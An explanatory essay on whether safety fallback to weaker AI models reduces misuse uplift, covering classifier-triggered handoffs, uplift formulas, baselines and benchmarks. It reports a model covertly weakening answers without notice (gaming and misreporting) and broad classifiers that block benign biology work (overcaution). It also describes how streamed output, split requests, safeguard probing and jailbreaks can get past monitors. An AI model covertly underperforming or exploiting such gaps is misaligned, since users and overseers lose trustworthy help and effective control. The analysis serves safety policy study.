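# Does a less capable fallback model reduce misuse uplift, or only lower the quality of harmful help?

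## What is a fallback model, and how does it differ from a refusal?

A fallback model is a less capable AI model that receives a request after a safety system has stopped a more capable model from answering it. The more capable model, which the user asked for, is called the primary model. Under the older practice of refusal, the user gets no help. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that pass some requests to a fallback instead. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors move high-risk cybersecurity traffic from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cybersecurity skills. Anthropic included a similar handoff in Claude Fable 5, which was the most capable model it had made generally available when it was released in June. In the later version Fable 5.2, as of November, blocked cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus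 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Both companies present the handoff as a safeguard. It is unclear whether the handoff lowers a malicious user's chance of causing harm or only gives that user a poorer version of the same help.

Requests are difficult to handle when their wording does not reveal their purpose. Someone who submits a program's source code and asks for its security flaws may be a maintainer who wants to fix them before anybody else finds them, or an intruder who wants to get in. Anthropic uses a very similar example in a July 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards to explain the term "dual use", which applies to knowledge or skills that serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

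If the primary model answers, both the maintainer and the intruder get the best available search for flaws, perhaps including one that few human experts would have spotted. If the system refuses, neither gets any help from it. The maintainer loses some hours or does without, and the intruder tries another tool or gives up. If a weaker model answers, both get a list that probably includes the ordinary flaws but not the subtle one. The maintainer is better off than with a refusal, and the intruder is too, unless the ordinary flaws are useless for the break-in or easy to find without any model.

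That last condition requires two more terms. Misuse uplift is the increase in a malicious user's chance of success from a model's help. The baseline is what the user would have had without that help, including other tools, published information and other models. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch post for the first Fable model, uplift means help towards serious harm that malicious actors "couldn't have received from other sources", such as search engines. Uplift therefore changes with the baseline. In its July post, Anthropic imagined a model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw revealed in December 2021. If no other tool could find it then, the discovery would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output from the same model provides no uplift.

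A safety classifier, a separate automated system, selects requests for special treatment by reading requests and outputs and flagging those that may enable harm. Because it works from text, which is a poor guide to who is asking, it also flags some harmless requests. Some of these false positives are errors, and others are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to trigger on a band of requests that it knows are probably benign, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones slip past. The classifiers at first flagged almost every biology question, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing that August.

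Fallback models exist largely because classifiers produce false positives. If a classifier flags someone who wants their lab results explained, a refusal leaves that person without help. An answer from the second-best model is, as Anthropic put it at launch, "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

### Refusing, holding back and handing over

A refusal is a response that gives no help with the request. The model itself may refuse because its developer trained it to. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and kept rerouting for traffic that only looks suspicious. A classifier can also impose a refusal by cutting the model off. If the system then offers no other model, the result is a hard block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, uses the term differently. It calls it a "refusal" whenever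 a classifier stops the first model, even if a second model then answers within the same reply and the user sees no refusal.

A reduced-depth answer helps, but with less detail, accuracy or skill than the primary model could give. The primary model can produce one by holding back. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to do this. Older training taught a model to judge the user's intent and then comply or decline, while the newer method scores the answer. An unsafe answer loses reward in proportion to its severity, and a helpful one earns reward even if it helps only indirectly. The model therefore learns to give a partial answer that nobody could directly act on in cases where it would once have declined. If asked about the source code, such a model might explain what kinds of flaw similar programs tend to have and how to guard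 against them, without identifying the line that contains one.

A fallback model answers as well as it can within the limits of its own safeguards. Any drop in quality comes from the model being less capable rather than from deliberately withholding information. The answer may still be long, detailed and specific, and on an easy task it may be no worse than the more capable model's.

The two methods also fail in different ways. A model that holds back still has the dangerous ability, so the protection depends on the model recognising when to hold back and then doing so. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) kept the underlying task fixed while varying the intent conveyed by the prompt, and found failures at both steps. Some models also changed their behaviour under minor paraphrases, and some gave answers that were abstract but still unsafe. With a handoff, the protection depends on the classifier triggering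 and on the second model lacking the dangerous ability. If the second model has that ability, the handoff alone will not stop it from helping.

A model can also hold back without telling the user, and at launch Fable 5 used both a visible method and an invisible one. It passed cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model and notified the user. For requests about cutting-edge AI development, Fable 5 itself gave a deliberately weakened answer without notice, which Anthropic estimated would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers objected that a tool should either do the job or make plain that it will not. One of them called the policy "secret sabotage", and within about a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Concealment has some logic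 against malicious users, who have no reason to look elsewhere for a better answer if they don't know that this one is bad, but it misleads legitimate users in the same way.

Falling back does not guarantee an answer either. The fallback model has its own training and may have its own classifiers (Opus 5, which takes Fable's biology requests, does), so it can also refuse. As Anthropic describes its system, a software developer may list several fallback models, each of which gets the request if the one before it declines. If all of them decline, the user receives the last refusal. For some categories of flagged request, Anthropic recommends no fallback model, and under its default setting the user receives the first refusal. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts interventions, so it does not measure how many of those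 users got help or how many wanted to do harm.

### Switching models for other reasons

AI services also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. A company may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or move traffic to a second model while the first is overloaded or down. Engineers call some of this fallback too, and the systems that do the switching can look much like those used for safety.

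But a company that routes requests to save money wants the cheap model to answer as well as the expensive one, and a drop in quality that users notice is a failure. A safety fallback is meant to be less capable. In Anthropic's system, only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback. If the primary model is overloaded or has a server error, the developer gets an error instead. A weaker answer during an outage doesn't show that anyone considered the request dangerous.

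### Two theses about the weaker answer

The argument for safety fallback is that the danger comes from what only the strongest model can do. The developer already sells the weaker model and has accepted its risks, and a request sent to that model gets no help from the primary model's extra abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* puts this most bluntly, saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 hands to it. Anthropic's own wording is more modest. The company wrote in August that Opus 5 "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user", which leaves room for some assistance.

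Two considerations favour this thesis. First, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, and serious attacks are usually long and complex. Second, Anthropic's proposed scale for how much an attacker gains from getting past a model's safeguards gives lower scores to methods that yield many outputs of which only some work, because the attacker must then supply the expert judgement that the model should have replaced. By the same reasoning, a weak model's mistakes offer some protection, though less against experts, who can tell good output from bad, than against novices.

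The opposing thesis is that a worse answer to a harmful request is still help. A malicious user only needs an answer good enough to get past the current obstacle, and even an ambitious attack includes many ordinary steps. The system also has another model answer the request right after flagging it as one that may enable harm. Anthropic's point about the better experience applies to intruders too, since what makes the weaker answer useful to the maintainer can make it useful to an intruder who sent the same words.

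Some of the best evidence for this second view comes from Anthropic. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. In June 2026, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. For that task, a handoff from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would not have reduced the help available to a malicious user. Anthropic instead concluded that Fable 5 had given nobody anything uniquely dangerous, since so many other models could do the same routine work. Both conclusions fit the results, because the first compares the fallback model with the primary model and the second compares the primary model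 with the baseline.

The theses conflict only if each has to hold for every task. If only the primary model can do a task, the fallback model fails at it and the handoff prevents the uplift. When the fallback model can do the task too, the malicious user still gets the help they wanted. Whether that matters depends on what the user could have done without the models. If a free scanner would have found the same flaw, for example, a refusal would have prevented little. The dispute is therefore about tasks that the fallback model can do at least partly and that the user could not have done by other means. On those tasks, the fallback model's weaker answer still provides some uplift, called residual uplift.

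How much more uplift a fallback gives than a refusal depends partly on whether the baseline includes access to the fallback model. Customers can query Opus 4.8 directly, and according to Anthropic's documentation, developers can usually get an answer to a declined request by sending it to another Claude model. If the user could have asked Opus 4.8 anyway, the handoff saves them a step and adds little else. But if the right comparison is with a developer that blocks this help on all its models, everything Opus 4.8 contributes counts as uplift.

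Requests are harder to sort by difficulty in advance than tasks are on paper. Anthropic tries to do this for vulnerability finding. It aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and it treats flaws they can find as low risk. But a request to search a program for flaws reads the same whichever kind the program contains, and many programs contain both. In the example of the maintainer and the intruder, the weaker model would have given the intruder the ordinary flaws but not the subtle one. That would prevent the break-in only if the intruder needed the subtle flaw.

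## How do current systems pass a flagged request to a weaker model?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run automated checks on the traffic to their most capable models and pass some flagged requests to a weaker model. The two companies differ in what triggers the handoff, how long it lasts and which flagged requests they don't pass to another model. Those choices affect how much help a malicious user still receives.

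Anthropic has described its design in more detail. It introduced the design with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and has since extended it, with changes, to Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### How the classifiers decide

Fable 5 runs its safety classifiers on every request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. (Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it.) First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the primary model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier reviews it. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block.

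Anthropic trained that classifier on harmful cybersecurity exchanges, variants that imitate the jailbreaks (attempts to get past safeguards) that most worried the company, and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many steps on its own, because it regards those as the route to widespread abuse.

The biology classifier learns from written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that separate safeguarded content from permitted content. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from internal and outside experts, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 still passes requests that Anthropic considers dual-use to the fallback model, including ones in virology, toxicology and molecular design. This can affect legitimate drug research, as one of Anthropic's own examples shows.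 To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist doing similar work with Fable 5 today would probably get the fallback model.

The checks also cover everything the model reads. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists stored memories, files, web search results and material from connected services. A passage in a document that the user has never read can therefore trigger a handoff.

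### From the flag to the second answer

A classifier can trigger before the primary model starts writing or partway through its answer. Anthropic's apps then rerun the blocked request on a weaker model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it.

In Anthropic's API, what happens to a half-finished answer depends on how the software using the API receives it. If the software waits for the complete answer, the system leaves out whatever the primary model had written and the fallback model starts over, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. If the software streams the answer, receiving the text piece by piece as the model writes, the first part has already arrived, and the fallback model gets that text as context and continues from it. It does not get the primary model's reasoning or unfinished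 tool calls.

A streamed answer can contain work by both models, so a malicious user may get more than the weaker model's help. Suppose someone asks for a way to break into a program, and the primary model explains the program's subtlest flaw before the classifier triggers. The fallback model might never have found that flaw, but it now has the explanation in its context. A hard block at the same moment would leave the user with the same explanation but no model to develop it further.

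Long tasks raise a similar issue, because a classifier may need to see several steps before the task's purpose is clear. Anthropic measured this on ExploitBench, a test in which a model gets up to 300 turns to build a working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The work done in those early turns may be of little use. When Anthropic ran offensive cybersecurity tests at launch with Fable 5 set to block instead of falling back, the model made no progress on the tasks. But nobody in those launch tests tried to evade the safeguards, so the results are weak evidence about a user who hides the purpose of a task for as long as possible.

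After a handoff in the apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model. The user can switch back at any time, but the classifiers may trigger again while the original request remains in the conversation. For developers who have turned fallback on, the API records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. Anthropic's stated reason is that the primary model would predictably decline again on every turn, and each attempt would cost money. Anthropic also warns developers that the system may try the primary model again at any time.

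A single false positive can lower the quality of many later answers. If a harmless biology question switches a user to the weaker model, that model will also help with the cover letter they ask about later in the same conversation, unless they notice the switch and reverse it.

### Automatic in the apps, optional in the API

Anthropic's apps, including its programming tool Claude Code, automatically switch flagged requests to a less capable model by default. If a user turns this off, the app pauses when a classifier flags a request, and the user can edit the message or choose to send it to a less capable model, so the weaker model is available under either setting.

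By default, the API blocks a flagged request outright. The developer's software receives a normal response marked as a refusal, with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" that identifies the policy area. To get an answer from a fallback model instead, the developer has to opt in. The simplest way is to accept Anthropic's default routing, which picks a recommended fallback model for each category. Developers can also name up to three models from a list that Anthropic permits for the primary model. Anthropic's servers don't provide fallback for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the models with these classifiers, or for requests submitted in batches, so developers must resend flagged requests themselves in those cases.

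The same flagged request may get an answer from Opus 4.8 in the Claude app and a refusal in another company's product, only because that company's programmers never turned fallback on. The difference does not depend on how dangerous the request is. Leaving fallback off by default in the API also gives little protection against a malicious user who writes their own software, since that user can turn it on or resend the request to another model. The default mainly keeps people who use other companies' products from getting a model that the product's makers did not choose.

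Anthropic uses billing as a minor deterrent. It normally doesn't charge for a refusal that arrives before any output, but it does if the refusal falls under biology, frontier AI development or extraction of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, because someone who sends thousands of test requests must pay for each. Cybersecurity refusals are still free because Anthropic limits the charge to categories with few false positives.

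### Which requests go where

Anthropic sets the rule separately for each primary model and each category of request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5, and the corresponding help page for Fable gave these destinations in October 2026:

| Primary model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
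|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | Accounts conflict |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Hard block |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Hard block |

Help Net Security reported that in November Fable 5.2 used the same destinations for cybersecurity and biology. "No fallback" in the table means Opus 5 has no classifier that passes requests of that type to another model, so it normally answers them itself. But it keeps narrower biology safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8.

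The table lists Opus 5 as both a fallback model and a primary model. Anthropic considers it weak enough to receive Fable 5's biology requests because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long, real-world research tasks. But Anthropic considers Opus 5 strong enough in cybersecurity to need its own fallback, the older Opus 4.8. In the table, requests in each category go to the newest Opus model that does not itself hand over requests in that category.

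A developer can also replace the fallback model with a more capable one. At launch in June, all of Fable 5's visible handoffs went to Opus 4.8. By 7 August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better than Opus 4.8 in all areas. A malicious user's flagged biology request therefore went to a more capable model in August than in June, although the primary model had not changed. Anyone estimating residual uplift has to state which fallback model the estimate covers and for what date.

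The requests that trigger a handoff have also changed. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hand over requests to generate exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), carry out penetration tests (authorised trial attacks) or scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities, but they scan source code themselves. Fable 5.1 also does this, at every level of access, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published on 1 September. A software maintainer who asks for the flaws in source code can now expect the primary model to do the search, and so can an intruder who sends the same request. Instead of handing off that search, Anthropic intervenes later, when someone asks for help using a flaw in an attack.

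In distillation, someone uses one model's outputs to train another. Anthropic wants to stop competitors from copying Fable's abilities this way and then releasing them without safeguards. When Fable launched, Anthropic sent flagged distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block them outright, and the developer documentation recommends no fallback for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. In October, Fable's help page still listed distillation among the requests that fall back, so Anthropic's descriptions of Fable's behavior are inconsistent. The hard block affects legitimate users less here than it would in biology, because they can still ask for a short explanation of an answer or use the API's summary of the model's reasoning.

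### Two layers for biology

In biology, Anthropic uses both a hard block and a fallback, based on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy existing kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new agent from beginning to end without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

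Anthropic treats Mythos 5, and therefore Fable 5, as having CB-1 capabilities, as it has treated many earlier models. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. The strongest evidence that the model might reach CB-2 came from an exercise in which teams of biologists used it to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. In support of its conclusion, Anthropic cited the model's weakness at producing new ideas and its poor strategic judgement, including a tendency to carry out plans in which it had already found flaws. The company reached the same two conclusions about the next version in September and kept the same biology safeguards.

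Anthropic uses what it calls blocking classifiers for known weapons and has deployed them with all its recent frontier models. They cover a narrow range of requests. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this range was enough, because well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with highly risky research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore added much broader classifiers that restrict frontier biological research and pass flagged requests to an Opus model.

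Anthropic says that the broader classifiers cause a fallback, but describes the narrow ones as "blocking." This implies that a request flagged as help with a known weapon never goes to a second model. Developers cannot easily check this from the refusals they receive, because Anthropic's list of categories has one entry for biology and no separate entry for known weapons.

The division makes sense because the weaker models might also give dangerous help with a known weapon, while Anthropic says that help with a novel one requires abilities that only its strongest models come close to having.

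The narrow layer also protects the fallback model. A request about a known weapon might trigger only the broad classifier on Fable 5 and so go to Opus 5, whose own safeguards could still stop the answer. Requests that only the broad layer covers have no second barrier. These are dual-use questions that Anthropic does not want its best model to answer but lets a weaker one answer, and a malicious user could still gain something from those answers.

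Neither layer protects against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic wrote that a determined, highly sophisticated state actor could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI began rerouting flagged requests in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a rating that requires extra safeguards under the company's risk framework. OpenAI reroutes only requests flagged for cybersecurity, and GPT-5.2 is the only fallback model.

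OpenAI's first version differed from Anthropic's system mainly in what was flagged. Anthropic's classifiers flag a request, and the handoff then covers that conversation. OpenAI used account-level checks, so a flag could still apply when a developer moved to another task. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals verify their identity and companies apply for whole teams. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

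An account-level check can catch misuse that checking each request separately would miss, because a series of requests can reveal a purpose that none of them reveals alone. A person who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests would then lose the stronger model for all of them. A mistaken flag also does more harm, because a developer whose security testing resembles an attack could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated programming too, and would have to verify their identity to get it back.

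At first, some OpenAI users could be rerouted to the weaker model without any notice in the product, although OpenAI had publicly described the practice. Its API logs showed which model had responded, but only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a message when rerouting occurred. OpenAI promised to add the message to its other products within days.

OpenAI wrote these rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, and they do not establish whether its later models reroute flagged requests or refuse them.

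### The covert safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic's fourth category, frontier AI development, did not originally use a fallback model. Instead, Fable 5 gave covertly weakened answers, for example to requests for help building the systems that train large models or designing specialised AI chips.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critical essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, preserves the system card's original wording on this safeguard, which Anthropic has since removed. According to that wording, Anthropic could modify the prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or use a small amount of additional training to change the model's responses. In each case, the answer would still come from Fable 5.

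Anthropic restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contractual ban does little to stop those most willing to break it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it hid the restriction. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find where it triggers, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

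Anthropic accepted the risk of probing in cybersecurity and biology, where the possible harm is more immediate than in AI development, and this made its secrecy for AI development requests harder to defend. Lambert wrote that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, and he asked why it had not simply built a classifier to downgrade AI research requests too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI".

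Other critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, Goldman reported. He thought the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the limits would affect researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. On this last concern, Anthropic said the safeguard targeted only a narrow set of tasks and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

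Anthropic promised a visible safeguard by 10 June. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The company rewrote the relevant parts of the system card on 11 June. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

The change addressed the complaint about concealment, but not the complaints about Anthropic's power over its competitors. Lambert praised the speed of the correction but said it did not fully repair trust. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

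After the change, a flagged user could still get help from Opus 4.8 with building a training system. Anthropic could in principle choose how much the covert method weakened the help, whereas the reduction from a fallback depends on how much worse the older model is at the task.

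## How is marginal uplift calculated, and against what baseline?

Working out how much help a handoff takes away requires three probabilities: the user's chance of success with the primary model, with the fallback model and at the baseline. Misuse uplift is the difference that a model makes:

uplift = P(success with the model's help) − P(success at the baseline)

Marginal uplift is this quantity with the baseline stated. The share of the primary model's uplift that a fallback removes is:

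share removed = (P strong − P weak) ÷ (P strong − P baseline)

P strong is the user's chance of success with the primary model, and P weak is the chance with the fallback model. The first bracket is how much that chance drops when the fallback model answers instead of the primary model. The second bracket is the total amount the primary model would have added to the user's chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder trying to break into a company's network has a 12% chance of success with the primary model, 5% with the fallback model and 2% with only the internet. Compared with the internet alone, the primary model would add 10 percentage points and the fallback model adds 3. The handoff therefore removes 7 of the 10 points, or 70% of the uplift, and leaves a residual uplift of 3 points. The intruder is still two and a half times as likely to succeed with the fallback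 model as with the internet alone.

Now suppose the developer also sells the weaker model to anyone, and that model answers this kind of request. Both models give the same answers as before, but the intruder could have used the weaker one from the start, so the baseline is 5%. The primary model would add 7 points and the fallback adds nothing, so the handoff removes all of the uplift.

Other baselines give other results. Every number in this table is invented:

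| What the intruder could use anyway | P baseline | Uplift from the primary model | Residual uplift | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2% | 10 points | 3 points | 70% |
| Internet and a rival's weak model | 4% | 8 points | 1 point | 87.5% |
| The fallback model itself | 5% | 7 points | 0 | 100% |
| A rival's model as good as the primary model | 12% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

If the intruder's only alternative is the internet, handing the request to the fallback model lowers their chance of causing harm but still provides some uplift. If the fallback model is already on sale, the handoff provides no uplift. In the last row, the original model provides no uplift either, so the handoff only gives the intruder a worse answer than they could get elsewhere.

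P weak must be the chance of success for a user who has both the fallback model's answer and everything in the baseline. Otherwise the formula can give impossible results. For example, if the baseline included a rival's model that gave the intruder an 8% chance, putting the fallback's 5% into the formula would give a share of 175%. The intruder would ignore the worse answer and keep the 8% chance, unless the worse answer misled them.

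The 70% reduction also applies only to requests that the classifier catches. If it caught 90% of harmful requests (also an invented number) and the primary model answered the rest, the average chance of success would be 5.7%, and the system as a whole would remove 63% of the uplift.

### From open models to company policies

Much of this reasoning comes from an earlier dispute about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot monitor how people use these models or take them back after release, so some researchers warned of misuse, often supporting the warning by showing that a model could produce something dangerous. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues for measuring marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An earlier policy brief had recommended the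 same comparison, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

In one of their examples, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, depending on whether they look only at the model's output or compare it with a web search.

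Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst names the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

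They also tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual input until something breaks, and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without expertise produce images of a specific person.

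The low rating for software flaws applied to the models and tools of early 2024. By July 2026, Anthropic was trying to stop Fable 5 from finding very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top security experts can identify. Both the available tools and the best models had improved by then, and marginal risk depends on the gap between them.

Kapoor and colleagues allowed the baseline for an open release to be the world as it is or an alternative, such as offering the same model only through the developer's servers. They wrote that an analyst using the second baseline should examine how well the safeguards on those servers work instead of assuming that a closed release is safer. The same caution applies when comparing a fallback with a refusal. In the invented example, a refusal keeps the intruder at 2% only if the intruder cannot get past it or find the same help elsewhere.

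This comparison is still recommended more often than it is carried out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm an open model will eventually do, partly because later training by users can weaken its protections. A developer that runs a fallback model on its own servers can at least repeat the comparison and change the model, as Anthropic did when it moved Fable's biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

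Developers now use baselines in their policies for closed models. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons each specify a kind of user. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist. A model could greatly increase one group's chances of success and barely change the other's, so a baseline has to specify the kind of user as well as the tools they have.

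Companies have not settled which tools to include in the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this "baselining challenge" an open question that might benefit from common practices. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In cybersecurity, the baseline is hard to set partly because a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

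Anthropic's posts don't fully specify the baseline. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic gave search engines as an example of the other sources a malicious user might have. Three weeks later, in an outline of how to rate jailbreaks, it counted "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools. In the invented example, the fallback removes 70% of the uplift if the baseline is a search engine and 100% if the baseline includes the weaker model.

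A baseline that includes other models rises as companies release better ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has a 2% chance of success using only the internet, and 5%, 8% and 12% with three successive models. Each developer may reasonably call its model's increase of three or four percentage points small, even though the three models together have raised the chance by ten.

The safeguards on other companies' models also matter. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two with the weakest safeguards and none for the two with the strongest. If a user can get dangerous help from a poorly guarded model as capable as Fable 5, the situation is close to the last row of the table, however well Anthropic guards its own model.

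The baseline probability is harder to estimate when the information is already published. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic saw no meaningful uplift in examples a researcher shared from an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, because it concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and the rest contained only general information from public sources. That conclusion is reasonable if the information was general, but a public document can be useless to someone who doesn't know it exists or can't tell it from inaccurate ones. Showing that public sources exist therefore doesn't establish P baseline, which is the chance that this user would have succeeded with them.

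### Measuring a strong model against a weak one

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, use a weak AI model as the baseline. They define misuse uplift on a set of harmful tasks, T, as:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Each r is a misuse rate, the proportion of tasks that an attacker completes correctly. r_attack is the rate when the attacker tries to get help from a strong model with safeguards, and r_weak is the rate when the attacker gives the tasks to a weak model that does not refuse. The attacker already has the weak model on their own computer, so anything the weak model can do counts as zero uplift.

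This definition only works with hard tasks. If the weak model can already complete nearly everything in the set, the strong model can add almost nothing, even if it is far more dangerous in general. Brown and colleagues found this problem in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use to test safeguards. On its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, most of the models they tested scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak, so even a perfect model could add less than 20 points to those scores.

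The researchers therefore built a harder set by having GPT-4.1 rewrite existing test questions into 4,800 more harmful and more difficult candidates. They kept the 4,042 for which several strong models agreed on the answer, then narrowed these to the 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused. Removing the questions that weak models could usually answer left only 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

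GPT-5 refused almost all of the biology questions when the researchers asked them directly, so it answered 1.3% correctly. The most effective attack they tried raised this to 50.6%. The weak model scored about as well as random guessing. GPT-5 therefore gave an attacker substantial uplift when its safeguards failed, but an attacker who asked GPT-5 directly would have done better with the weak model.

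If the weak model in this definition were the fallback model, Δ would equal P strong − P weak, the first bracket in the formula for the share removed. But Brown and colleagues' weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model much less capable than Opus 4.8. Their method of choosing questions would also bias a test of a fallback system, because leaving out every question the weak model can answer will make that model look harmless.

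Suppose, in a hypothetical test of 100 harmful tasks, a user can complete 40 at the baseline, 70 with the fallback model and 90 with the primary model, and each stronger option can do everything the weaker ones can. The primary model adds 50 tasks and the fallback adds 30, so switching to the fallback removes 40% of the uplift. If a researcher keeps only the 30 tasks that the fallback fails, the user can complete 20 of them with the primary model and none with the fallback. The measured reduction in uplift rises to 100%, although neither model has changed. Hard tasks can show that a strong model provides uplift, but a test of the fallback also needs tasks of medium difficulty, where the weaker model may succeed and the user alone would not.

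### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

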